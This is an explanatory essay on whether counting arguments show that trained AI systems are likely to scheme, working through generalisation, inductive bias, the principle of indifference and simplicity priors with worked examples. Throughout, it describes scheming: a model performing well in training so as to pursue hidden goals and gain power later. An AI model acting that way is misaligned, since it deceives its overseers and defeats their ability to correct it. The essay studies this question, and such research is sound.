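# Can the generalisation of neural networks be assumed, or derived from simplicity and inductive bias?

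## What is the dispute about, and what does one need to know to follow it?

In the debate about AI risk, a counting argument is an inference from how many possible models have some property to how likely training is to produce one that does. The best-known example concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, argued that scheming is a serious possibility because a very wide variety of goals would lead a system to scheme, while only a few specific goals would make it perform well for some other reason. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks overfit, meaning that they fit their training examples but do badly on new ones. Networks mostly do well on new examples, so Belrose and Pope concluded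 that the reasoning is unsound.

The two sides differ widely on how likely scheming is. Carlsmith put the probability at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a system that is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals and understands its own situation. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. The counting argument matters here because Carlsmith thinks a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers depends on some version of it.

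### Carlsmith's argument

Suppose that developers reward a system for collecting gold coins, and that it collects them well. It might simply want gold coins within the episode, the stretch of activity over which training scores it. It might want something that nearly always goes along with coins, or it might want the reward itself. Or it might be a schemer, which wants something else entirely and collects coins because a good record in training helps it to gain power later. Carlsmith then reasons as follows:

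1. The non-schemers need fairly specific goals: coins, a close correlate of coins, or reward.
2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal. It could want paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness, provided that scheming really is a good way to get them.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers do well in training.
4. Other things equal, then, training will probably produce a schemer.

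The four steps above allow for selection, since they concern only systems that get high reward. The claim is that schemers are the majority even among those systems. Carlsmith rejects the cruder argument that starts from all possible goals, most of which are bad. He compares it to arguing that cars are hard to build because most arrangements of car parts are not a car, when nobody arranges the parts at random.

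Carlsmith describes a "strict counting argument", which infers that a model is probably a schemer because more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers, but he does not rely on it. The inference would work if training were equally likely to produce each high-scoring model. But schemers differ from other models in ways that may affect training. For example, they have to do extra reasoning about when to behave, which may reduce their performance. Similarly, if Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and Bob likes Mexican food better, the ratio is a poor guide to where he ate. Even a huge ratio is not necessarily hard to overcome. In an example with invented numbers, Carlsmith supposes there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals, a preference for non-schemers worth a hundred steps would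 cancel that ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

Carlsmith is moved by a looser version, the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, and unless someone has a strong account of why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves real weight. The number of goals no longer fixes a probability, but it still affects how much weight a possibility gets. For example, a model could play along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, and Carlsmith would not give that possibility similar weight, since it depends on one odd goal.

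Carlsmith admits that the hazy argument is "unprincipled and informal". It is harder to refute than the strict one but also weaker, because good evidence about what training favours could outweigh it. Belrose and Pope think their objection defeats both versions, since one can just as easily write a hazy argument that networks will overfit.

Both versions also depend on the word "more". Carlsmith notes that the space of possible goals seems infinite, in which case nobody can count it. "Most" then has a meaning only if one has a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets of possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post of May 2026, makes the general point that "random" means nothing until one knows how the sampling works. In December 2025, a commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* raised the same objection to the claim that there are, in some sense,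 vastly more schemers than models that aim at whatever training selects for. The commenter said that such counts are not valid unless they start from the preferences that neural networks have before they see any data.

### Learning from examples

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. Developers start with random weights and a set of training examples, each an input $x_i$ paired with the right output $y_i$. They measure the average error on those examples,

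$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $f_\theta$ for the network with those weights, and $L$ for the penalty on a wrong answer. Gradient descent then changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error fastest, and repeats this many times. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, each step uses only a small random sample of the examples.

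A neural network should do well on new inputs, not only on its training examples. Isola's MIT lecture *NN Generalization* (2024) illustrates the difference with a filing cabinet in which each training example is filed under its input. The cabinet holds the right answer for every training input and no answer for any other. To find out whether a network does better than this, developers keep some examples from the same source out of training and test the network on those. If it does well on them, it generalises. If it fits the training data but does badly on the test data, it has overfitted.

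A small example shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose that a process produces points on the line $y = 2x + 1$, with $x$ between 0 and 3, and that a learner sees three of them: (0, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 7). If the learner may use cubic curves, then every curve of the form

$$y = 2x + 1 + c\,x(x-1)(x-3)$$

fits the three points exactly, whatever the number $c$, because the last term is zero at each of them. At $x = 2$ the curve passes through $5 - 2c$. The right answer is 5, so the learner needs $c = 0$, and nothing in the training data favours that value over $c = 10$, which gives −15.

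The data don't determine $c$, so the choice depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some of the functions that fit its data over others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes one way to introduce a bias deliberately. The learner is given a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$ and $\gamma$ is greater than 1, so that coefficients of higher powers are penalised more heavily. Of the cubics through the three points, the one with the smallest penalty when $\gamma = 10$ has $c \approx -0.02$ and predicts 5.04 at $x = 2$.

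A bias can also come from the training method, without an explicit penalty. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) gives a simple case. When the prediction is a weighted sum of fixed quantities, as it is for a cubic, gradient descent on the squared error with small steps ends at the exact fit nearest to its starting point. If all four coefficients start at zero, this gives $c \approx -0.23$ and a prediction of 5.46. Both learners therefore have an inductive bias and fit the data perfectly, but one's error on the new point is about ten times the other's. Knowing that a learner has an inductive bias is not enough to tell whether the bias is a good one.

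Neural networks often have far more weights than training examples, and, according to Vardi, most of the solutions that fit the training data do not generalise well. Yet gradient-based training tends to find ones that do, even when developers add no penalty for complexity. Most researchers therefore try to explain this by some implicit bias, which they have only partly identified for deep networks.

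### Functions, algorithms and parameter settings

"The model" can mean three different things, and the number of models depends on which is meant. In addition on a twelve-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. The function is the complete table of answers, with 144 entries, one for each pair of hours. An algorithm is a procedure for producing those answers. One algorithm looks up each answer in the table. Another adds the two numbers and subtracts 12 if the sum exceeds 12. Another starts at the first number and counts forward by the second. These different algorithms all compute the same function.

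Networks do differ in this way. Nanda and colleagues found that small networks trained on this kind of addition use a procedure now known as the Clock, which places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks of similar structure often use another procedure, the Pizza, which works from the average of the two positions on the circle. Networks switched sharply from one to the other as the experimenters varied the networks' width and the strength of attention, the mechanism by which such networks combine information from different inputs. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza side by side. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one network can contain both procedures, and argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the variety. The number of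 algorithms therefore depends on how finely one describes them.

A parameter setting is one assignment of numbers to all the weights, and a huge number of settings can compute the same function. If a layer has ten interchangeable units, one can reorder them, together with their connections, in 3,628,800 ways without changing any output. Isola gives a more extreme example, a model that outputs $10^{-100} f(x) + (1 - 10^{-100})\,g(x)$, where $f$ and $g$ are themselves networks. The weights of $f$ could take almost any ordinary values, and the model would still behave like $g$.

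Suppose that only two functions fit some training data, and that 990 parameter settings compute one of them while 10 compute the other. Counting functions gives even odds, while counting settings gives odds of 99 to 1. We can't infer from either count how likely training is to find each function without knowing how training picks, but SGD operates on weights, so counting only functions leaves out something that could matter a great deal. Wilson also connects parameters to functions, in terms of priors, which are weightings of the possibilities fixed before seeing the data. A prior over parameters induces a prior over functions, and on the Bayesian view the prior over functions controls how well the model generalises.

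Carlsmith's argument counts goals. Many algorithms could pursue the same goal, and many parameter settings could implement each algorithm. To conclude that one kind of goal is more likely because there are more goals of that kind, one has to specify how much weight each goal receives when added up over all of its algorithms and parameter settings.

### New data of the same kind, and data of a new kind

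"Generalisation" normally means that a network does well on new examples from the same source as its training data, which is what a test set measures. Why networks do this is easily confused with a second question, how they behave on kinds of input that training did not cover. Researchers call this out-of-distribution generalisation.

The cubic with $c \approx -0.02$ stays close to the line between 0 and 3, but at $x = 100$ it gives about −21,000, while the line gives 201. Tests on points between 0 and 3 would have revealed little of this difference.

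The same thing can happen with what looks like a goal. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to go for the coin. The two behaviours earn the same score on any new level with the coin in its usual place. The commenter saw reason for hope, though, because the problem went away when the coin's position varied in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes. The agent did not learn some bizarre rule that happened to fit the altered episodes, although it could have.

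Scheming mainly concerns the question about new kinds of input. A schemer does well in training by definition, and it would do well on a test set from the same source. It would differ from a network that isn't scheming when it had a real opportunity to gain power. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivations behind it. A good test score therefore rules out overfitting but not scheming. The score may still be indirect evidence about scheming, because the inductive bias that produced it also shapes what the network does on other inputs. Belrose and Pope add that performance in training predicts performance on test sets even when these look fairly different from the training data. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far such evidence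 extends.

### Three uses of generalisation in an argument

One can treat generalisation as an observed fact without a theory of why it happens. Belrose and Pope do this when they argue that, because networks do generalise, any style of reasoning that implies otherwise must be wrong.

One can also try to derive generalisation from a prior, such as a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. This means proving that a learner with that prior will do well on new data. The result applies to real training only to the extent that the prior matches it.

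Generalisation can also be a condition for choosing the prior. Another commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay defends counting arguments this way. The commenter argues that one needs simplicity, or some other distribution over inductive biases, to have something well-defined to count, and that the arguments would be much weaker if the algorithms did not generalise. On this approach, one discards any prior that implies overfitting and counts goals using the priors that remain.

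All three uses are legitimate, but the same piece of generalisation cannot serve as both a condition and a consequence. Suppose someone tries the penalty on cubics with $\gamma = 1$, gets a prediction of 5.46 at $x = 2$, and switches to $\gamma = 10$ because that gives 5.04. The good prediction at $x = 2$ is then no longer evidence for $\gamma = 10$, since it was the reason for choosing that value. It also doesn't establish what the curve will do at $x = 100$.

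## Does counting possible functions predict that networks overfit?

A uniform count over possible functions does predict overfitting, and the prediction is false. Belrose and Pope use this against Carlsmith's strict counting argument. Their parody keeps its four steps but replaces goals with behaviour on inputs outside the training set:

1. To generalise, a network must compute a fairly specific function.
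2. A network that overfits can give almost any output on inputs it has not seen.
3. In this sense, more of the possible models overfit than generalise.
4. Other things equal, then, training will probably produce a model that overfits.

The first three steps are true if all functions count equally. Networks usually generalise, so the move from step 3 to step 4 must be wrong. Carlsmith's strict argument makes the same move. Belrose and Pope add that the parody's premises are stronger than the original's. This seems right, because one can prove that most functions that fit a data set do badly on other data, while nobody has a comparable proof about goals.

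Before deep learning, many researchers believed something close to the parody, that a model with more parameters than data points was bound to overfit. The popular 2006 textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* illustrated the danger with polynomials. The cubics through (0, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 7) are a small example of the same danger.

### Four-digit addition

For a concrete case, Belrose and Pope take a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each number runs from 0 to 9,999, which gives 100,000,000 possible pairs. The sums run from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999 possible answers. A function assigns one answer to each pair, and the number of functions is therefore

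$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.10 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

Training on 992 problems fixes 992 of the answers and leaves the others free. The number of functions that fit is

$$19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008} \approx 2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}.$$

Addition is one of these functions. A function picked uniformly at random from the whole set gets each unseen sum right with probability 1/19,999, or about 0.005%. Only about one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ of the functions gets more than half of the unseen sums right. This share was too small for the software that Belrose and Pope tried, but it is easy to estimate using its logarithm.

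Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) reported the experiment in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on sets of 144 to 1,008 addition problems. With 992 problems, they tracked the test cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer, averaged over more than 600 networks. Because cross-entropy does not measure the share of right answers, it does not directly show that the networks got more than 50% right.

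But much weaker evidence is enough to refute the parody's conclusion. If all functions that fit are equally likely, the sums in the training set carry no information about the other sums, so extra training problems should not improve the predictions. Caballero and colleagues found that performance improves as the training set grows, and much more steeply beyond about 415 problems.

The network can compute only a minute fraction of the functions in this count, because writing down a single function in full takes about 179 megabytes, while the weights in the network's one block fill less than a megabyte. This limit does not explain why the network generalises. The 992 training answers take up less than two kilobytes, which leaves the network plenty of room to store them and do something arbitrary on other inputs. Researchers have also deliberately trained networks that fit their training data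 and fail on test data.

The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, since they can compute more functions and most of those generalise badly. But Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse, provided that developers adjust the initial weights and the step size to the width. They conclude that SGD is nothing like picking uniformly from the functions that fit the training data.

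### A case small enough to check

Yes/no functions of seven bits show the same problem with manageable numbers. An input is a string of seven zeros and ones, so there are $2^7 = 128$ inputs. A function assigns yes or no to each input, so there are $2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$ functions. If a learner sees the right answers for 64 of the inputs, each answer halves the number of functions that still fit, and $2^{64} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}$ remain.

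Now pick one of the remaining functions uniformly. For any unseen input, exactly half of them answer yes, because every function that fits has a partner that differs from it on that input alone. The number of right answers on the 64 unseen inputs therefore behaves like the number of heads in 64 tosses of a fair coin. It averages 32, or 50%. A score of 90% or more takes at least 58 right answers, and the number of functions that reach it is

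$$\sum_{k=58}^{64}\binom{64}{k} = 83{,}278{,}001.$$

That is about 4.5 in a trillion of the functions that fit.

More data would not help. After the learner has seen 127 answers, two functions remain, and they disagree about the last input. Even if all 127 answers followed a simple rule, such as yes whenever the first bit is 1, the last answer would still be equally likely to be yes or no. A learner with this measure cannot learn anything about unseen inputs, whatever the true function is.

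Philosophers know this result from the problem of induction, which is how to justify conclusions about unobserved cases. Wolfgang Schwarz imagines 1,000 ravens, the first 100 of which are observed to be black. Suppose each raven is either black or white, and every assignment of colours that fits the observations is equally probable. The probability that all the ravens are black is then $2^{-900}$, or about one in $10^{271}$. Schwarz concludes that a plausible principle for assigning equal probabilities has to avoid this result.

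Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments to the No Free Lunch theorems, which prove that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. In the seven-bit case, likewise, every learner averages 50% on the unseen inputs across all $2^{64}$ ways of completing the table. Gyges points out that such an average matters only if problems are drawn at random from the set of all possible problems. The problems people want to solve tend to resemble one another, and a learner can exploit the resemblance.

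Gyges also gives an example from biology. A random string of amino acids is very unlikely to be the protein that detects green light in the eye. But this protein is about 96% similar to the one that detects red light, so evolution could reach it from there in small steps. So a process of small steps can find something that a random draw would almost never find, but whether it finds what we want depends on the structure of the space and on where the process starts.

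### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the fault in both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The principle works for coins and dice, but they consider this weak evidence, since manufacturers design dice to land on each side equally often. Even with dice, it fails if we describe the outcomes differently. If we applied it to a die's final orientation in three dimensions, we would expect the die to often end up balanced on a corner or an edge. We could also describe an event as either happening or not, and would then have to give it a probability of 50%.

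In the raven example, the prediction depends on which alternatives we treat as equally probable. If we treat all assignments of colours as equally probable, the probability that the next raven is black is still 50% after 100 black ravens, so we learn nothing from experience. We can learn if we instead treat all numbers of black ravens, from 0 to 1,000, as equally probable. There is only one way for all 1,000 ravens to be black, but there are about $2.7 \times 10^{299}$ ways for exactly 500 of them to be black, so the all-black assignment gets far more weight than under the first distribution. After 100 black ravens, the probability that the next one is black is now 101/102, or about 99%.

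Joseph Bertrand published a geometrical version of the problem in 1889, and *Counting arguments in AI safety* applies it to claims about the goals of AI systems. Bertrand considered a circle and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on it. He asked how likely it is that a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than the triangle's sides.

- Choose the two endpoints at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
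- Choose a radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within half a radius of the centre, a region with a quarter of the circle's area. The probability is 1/4.

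Each answer is correct for some physical procedure. Spinning a pointer twice to get the endpoints gives 1/3, throwing straws at the circle from a distance gives 1/2, and throwing a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere inside it gives 1/4. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how the chord is chosen.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* compares a count of goals to a map projection on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. Describing a network by its goals leaves out most of the network, and the proportions among goals need not match the proportions among networks. A commenter replied that the choice of measure might hardly matter, because goals friendly to humans would take up a tiny share under almost any measure without very specific information built into it. The author answered that this reply is a counting argument about counting arguments and is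 open to the same objection.

The author added that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet selection readily produces legs. An outcome can therefore be highly probable even if its share is small under a natural-looking count. This doesn't establish how probable friendly goals are, and the author accepts that counts provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers train real systems.

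Rejecting the principle of indifference also leaves open what to believe instead, as Carlsmith complained in response to the parody. The commenter on the May 2026 post raised the same problem with a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI does not kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. Anyone who would take the bet seems to have some probability in mind. The post's author conceded this but was reluctant to bet at close to even odds.

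### Huemer's restriction

The philosopher Michael Huemer tries to save a restricted form of the principle in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009). He argues that if one variable explains another, we should apply the principle to the explanatory variable and derive the other's probabilities from it.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all side lengths are equally probable, the probability that a cube's side is shorter than half a foot is 1/2. But such a cube has faces smaller than a quarter of a square foot, and if all face areas are equally probable, the probability of that is 1/4. If the factory's machines set the length, and the length determines the area, Huemer's rule gives 1/2.

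Huemer wants the rule to support induction. *Here, I solve the problem of induction for you*, Huemer's informal summary of the paper, uses the example of inferring from many mean honey badgers that the next one will be mean. With the ravens, a common tendency might explain their colours. A uniform distribution over the possible strengths of that tendency again gives a probability of 101/102 for the next raven. Huemer calls the proposal a partial solution. Applying it requires knowing, or at least reasonably guessing, what explains what.

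Belrose and Pope do not accept Huemer's rule, but they consider whether it could save Carlsmith's counting argument for scheming. If a trained system had a separate slot for its goal, and the goal in that slot explained its behaviour, the rule would allow a uniform distribution over goals but not over behaviours. It could then rule out the parody without ruling out Carlsmith's argument. Belrose later explained that this part of the essay matters only to readers who still accept some form of the principle of indifference.

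The essay gives two reasons against such a slot. Belrose and Pope favour the view that "goal" summarises patterns of behaviour, so the behaviour comes first. They also argue that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts, which makes a separate goal slot unlikely. A commenter objected that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, yet organisms are very modular. This weakens the second reason, because training a network as a whole does not determine how modular it will become.

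For a trained network, Huemer's rule seems to apply at a more basic level than goals or behaviours. The initial weights, the data and the order of the training examples explain the final weights, which explain the outputs. But developers choose the distribution of the initial weights, so nobody needs a principle of indifference for them.

### When a count is well defined

A uniform distribution may not exist. On a finite set of $N$ functions, each function gets probability $1/N$, and the probabilities add up to 1. But there are infinitely many programs, because they are finite strings of any length. If every program had the same probability $p$, the total would be infinite for $p$ greater than zero and zero for $p$ equal to zero. The total can't be 1, so any probability distribution over all programs must favour some of them.

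Weights raise a similar problem, because there is no uniform probability distribution over all real numbers either. A computer stores each weight in a fixed format with finitely many values, so it is possible to count each value equally. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* proposes such a count for a very large transformer, and expects that only a vanishing fraction of the weight settings that make it superintelligent would also make it friendly. But about half of the values in the usual 32-bit format lie between −1 and 1, so counting stored values equally is very different from treating all numbers between, say, −1,000 and 1,000 as equally probable.

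Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has defended counting arguments for scheming, criticised the parody along these lines in a comment under Belrose and Pope's essay. Hubinger wrote that its analysis yields no well-defined mathematical object, and certainly not one that would predict generalisation. Alex Turner, another researcher in the field, disagreed with the first part. Turner defined the set of functions that fit the training data,

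$$F = \{\, f : f(x) = \text{label}(x) \text{ for every training input } x \,\},$$

and argued that this gives a perfectly well-defined count, with the network's parameter settings as a way to describe the functions.

Turner is right about both examples above. $F$ has $2^{64}$ members in the seven-bit case and about $2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ in the addition case, and every finite set has a uniform distribution. However, Turner's formula allows inputs and outputs to be any real numbers, which makes $F$ infinite, and defining the set does not determine how to weight its members. $F$ becomes finite again if it includes only the functions that a particular network can compute with weights and inputs in a fixed number format.

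Hubinger's answer relied on the second part of the criticism. Hubinger wrote that counting arguments should count algorithms rather than functions, because counting functions predicts overfitting. This false prediction is a good reason to reject the uniform measure over functions. But if a measure is chosen because it predicts generalisation, the fact that networks generalise is not evidence for it.

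### Four candidate measures

The debate includes three measures over functions besides the uniform one. The first comes from the distribution that developers use to initialise the weights, typically small random numbers around zero. This measure gives each function the total probability of all the parameter settings that compute it. Keeping only the settings that fit the training data gives a prediction for new inputs.

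A single artificial neuron shows how different this can be from a uniform count. The neuron receives two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs yes if

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b > 0,$$

and no otherwise. Draw $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ independently from the standard normal distribution, the usual bell curve around zero. There are 16 yes/no functions of two bits, so a uniform count gives each of them 6.25%. The random neuron computes "always yes" about 27.7% of the time. It never computes "yes if exactly one bit is 1", because no choice of the three numbers does so.

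Now suppose the training data give the answer yes for the inputs 00, 01 and 10. Two functions fit, "always yes" and "yes except on 11". Counting each function equally gives even odds of yes on 11, but about 95% of the random neurons that fit output yes there.

About 95% of the random neurons answer yes on 11, so they generalise very well if the true answer is yes and badly if it is no. The measure is well defined, but whether it predicts generalisation depends on the network and the function it has to learn. For large networks, nobody can work out the proportions by hand, so researchers have to estimate them by experiment. Training also moves the weights away from their starting values, and SGD may not find each function in proportion to its share of the settings.

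The second alternative is to feed random bits to a computer as its program, which leads to the universal prior. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a particular program of $n$ bits has probability $2^{-n}$. In the comments under the essay, Belrose objected to calling this indifference, arguing that no probability measure can assign the same probability to every infinite string of bits. Hubinger replied that the indifference applies to each bit as the computer reads it, and that the preference for short programs follows from this.

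Belrose's statement about infinite strings is wrong as it stands. Tossing a fair coin forever defines a probability measure that treats all infinite strings alike and gives each one probability zero. But Belrose is right that the result is not neutral between programs, because a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. The measure is well defined once one chooses a computer and decides how to treat programs that never stop. It predicts generalisation if a short program on that computer computes the true function.

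Hubinger usually prefers the third alternative, which limits the total amount of computation so that only finitely many possibilities remain. A circuit prior favours functions that a small circuit can compute, and a speed prior favours programs that finish quickly. For example, circuits with at most five two-input logic gates can compute at most about $3 \times 10^{15}$ of the $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ seven-bit functions.

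A function that agrees with the true one on only half of the inputs has less than a one in $10^{19}$ chance of matching 64 randomly chosen training examples. So if the true function is within the limit, probably none of the small circuits that are right only half the time will fit the data. Functions that agree with the true one more often are harder to exclude. If the true function needs many more gates, the limit rules it out.

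Running time alone is a less promising basis for generalisation, because looking up a stored answer can be very fast. A speed prior must also penalise program length to disfavour large tables of memorised answers.

| Measure | Is it well defined? | Does it predict generalisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over functions | Yes, if inputs and outputs are finite in number | No, predictions on new inputs stay at chance level |
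| Distribution of the initial weights | Yes, developers choose it | It depends on the network and the true function |
| Random bits fed to a computer | Yes, for a given computer and a rule about programs that never stop | Yes, if a short program computes the true function |
| Limits on circuit size or running time | Yes, for a given limit and weighting | Yes for circuit size, if a small circuit computes the true function; speed alone is not enough |

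### Turner's diagnosis and Belrose's

Turner and Belrose both reject the strict counting argument for scheming, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), which was inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, Turner says the mistake in both the parody and the original is to count functions instead of parameter settings. Some functions correspond to far more settings than others, as in the two-bit neuron example, and counting functions ignores this.

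A better counting argument is still possible, but it would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, which Turner considers much harder than counting functions. Turner also stresses that the criticism removes a common argument for expecting scheming but does not prove scheming impossible. A commenter on Turner's post objected that people associated with counting arguments, such as Hubinger, do not endorse counting functions.

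Hubinger agreed that a count over functions fails, and commented on Belrose and Pope's essay that the counting arguments Hubinger likes had always been about parameter settings. Turner found this hard to believe because Hubinger had spoken in an earlier talk as if there were only one model of a certain well-behaved type, whereas a network's internal symmetries mean that a vast number of parameter settings produce the same function. Turner also asked how Hubinger could count settings at all, since Hubinger admits that nobody understands parameter space well enough to do it effectively.

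Hubinger answered that the talk was a very high-level explanation, and that people should use the most realistic prior they can reason about, such as a circuit prior or a speed prior. This is reasonable when the real distribution is unknown, but the resulting count is informative about trained networks only to the extent that the chosen prior matches their real inductive bias. It has to match in how it weights schemers against other models, as well as in how it weights memorising against generalising.

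Turner thought the published essay was weaker than the draft, which had explained the mistake as one of counting functions. Belrose replied that the problem is not specific to functions, because reasoning from indifference is inappropriate in general. For weights, Belrose would use the distribution from which developers actually draw them. Belrose would not call this a counting argument, because it does not appeal to indifference, but allowed that this could be a matter of terminology.

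The parody by itself supports Turner's conclusion better than Belrose's. It shows that one uniform measure leads to false predictions about networks. Other measures, including the uniform one over numbers of black ravens, do allow learning. Belrose's general claim depends more on cases like Bertrand's chord, which show that indifference gives no answer until someone chooses how to describe the possibilities. Huemer thinks there can be good reasons for that choice, and the failure of the parody does not settle whether he is right.

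## How does a simplicity prior change the count?

If the training data follow a short rule, a simplicity prior gives that rule more weight than all the ways of memorising the data combined, which reverses the parody's result. In a comment under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger argued that a properly done count therefore predicts generalisation, and that the same kind of count can still favour schemers. The mathematics supports his claim about generalisation, but his claim about schemers needs further assumptions about the language used to describe goals.

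### A prior from random bits

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior, which comes from imagining a computer that reads its program from an endless tape of random bits. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes a common version, in which the computer reads the tape in one direction, writes its output on a second tape, and cannot change what it has written. The computer must be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer if its program begins with suitable instructions.

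The prior then takes four steps to build:

1. Toss a fair coin for each bit of the tape.
2. Let the computer read from the left until it has a complete program. No complete program may be the beginning of another one. This makes the programs "prefix-free", and it means that each tape starts with at most one program.
3. Give each program of $n$ bits the weight $2^{-n}$, which is the chance that a random tape starts with exactly those bits.
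4. Add up the weights of all the programs that compute the same function.

In symbols, the weight of a function $f$ on the computer $U$ is

$$P_U(f) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=f} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits, and $U(p)=f$ means that $p$ makes the computer compute $f$.

Suppose the programs 00, 0100 and 11010 all compute function A, while only 011 computes function B. Then A has weight 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/32, or about 34%, and B has weight 1/8, or 12.5%. If 0 were also a program, a tape beginning with 00 would count twice, and the programs' weights could add up to more than one.

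The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, $K_U(f)$, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. It is 2 for A and 3 for B. The shortest program contributes $2^{-K_U(f)}$ by itself, so the function's total weight is at least that large. Neth points out that the prior assumes both that a function deserves more weight if a shorter program produces it and that it deserves more weight if more programs produce it.

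Some programs run forever without giving an answer, so the weights add up to less than one and need rescaling. These programs also make the prior impossible to compute. If a short program is still running after a million years, no general method can determine whether it will ever produce the right output. If it does, it could contribute a large part of the total. One can only approximate the prior, for instance by setting a time limit for each program.

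To make a prediction, one discards the programs that disagree with the data and rescales the weights of the others.

### A line against a list

Suppose that the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 30 and the outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so that each output takes 8 bits to write down. A learner sees 20 points on the line $y = 2x + 1$. The program lengths below are invented, but their proportions are reasonable:

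- A program for a line takes 50 bits: 8 for the slope, 8 for the intercept and 34 for the instructions to multiply and add.
- A program that memorises takes 280 bits: 40 for the instructions to look up an answer in a list, 160 for the 20 answers in the data, and 80 for the answers to the 10 inputs that the learner has not seen.

The last 80 bits of the memorising program can be anything, since the data don't cover those inputs. So $2^{80}$ memorising programs fit the data, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, compared with a single 50-bit program for the line. If every program counts once, almost all the programs that fit are memorising ones, as in the parody.

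On a random tape, however, the line has a chance of $2^{-50}$. Each memorising program has a chance of $2^{-280}$, and all of them together have

$$2^{80} \times 2^{-280} = 2^{-200}.$$

The line therefore gets $2^{150}$ (about $1.4 \times 10^{45}$) times as much weight. The 80 free bits cancel out, so only the 200 bits that the memorising program needs to fit the data reduce its weight.

Counting tapes gives the same ratio. Of the tapes 280 bits long, $2^{230}$ begin with the program for the line, because the other 230 bits can be anything. Only $2^{80}$ contain a memorising program. Hubinger's central point is that a short program leaves all the later bits free, and that these bits, though they do nothing, should count just as much as the ones a memorising program uses for its arbitrary answers. Hubinger attributes the parody's mistake to treating the line as if it had only one implementation.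 One can write the same line in many ways, or keep adding comments to the shortest program without changing what it does.

Unlike the uniform measure over functions, this prior allows learning. Each point on the line after the second adds 8 bits to the memorising program and none to the program for the line, so it multiplies the line's advantage by 256. After three points, the advantage is 16,384 to 1. But the universal prior predicts generalisation only where a short program produces the data. If the 20 answers were random numbers, no line would fit, and the memorising programs would keep their weight.

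Belrose and Pope meant their second parody to discredit the argument that schemers can have simpler goals than other models because almost any goal will do. They used similar reasoning to try to show that simplicity predicts overfitting too. A network that overfits can do something very simple outside the training set, such as always giving the same answer, while a network that generalises must do something complicated there. Overfitting would therefore be simpler, and training should favour it.

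Carlsmith replied that it does not seem simple to fit the training data and then switch to a very different function elsewhere. In the example above, a program could follow the line on the 20 training inputs and answer 0 on the other 10. It would need the 50 bits for the line, 25 bits to record which 20 of the 30 inputs are in the training set, 8 bits for the constant, and perhaps 12 bits for the instruction to switch. At 95 bits, the program gets about one 35-trillionth of the weight of the plain line. If the training inputs were the numbers from 1 to 20, recording where to switch would take 5 bits instead of 25, but the program would still get only about one 34-millionth of the line's weight.

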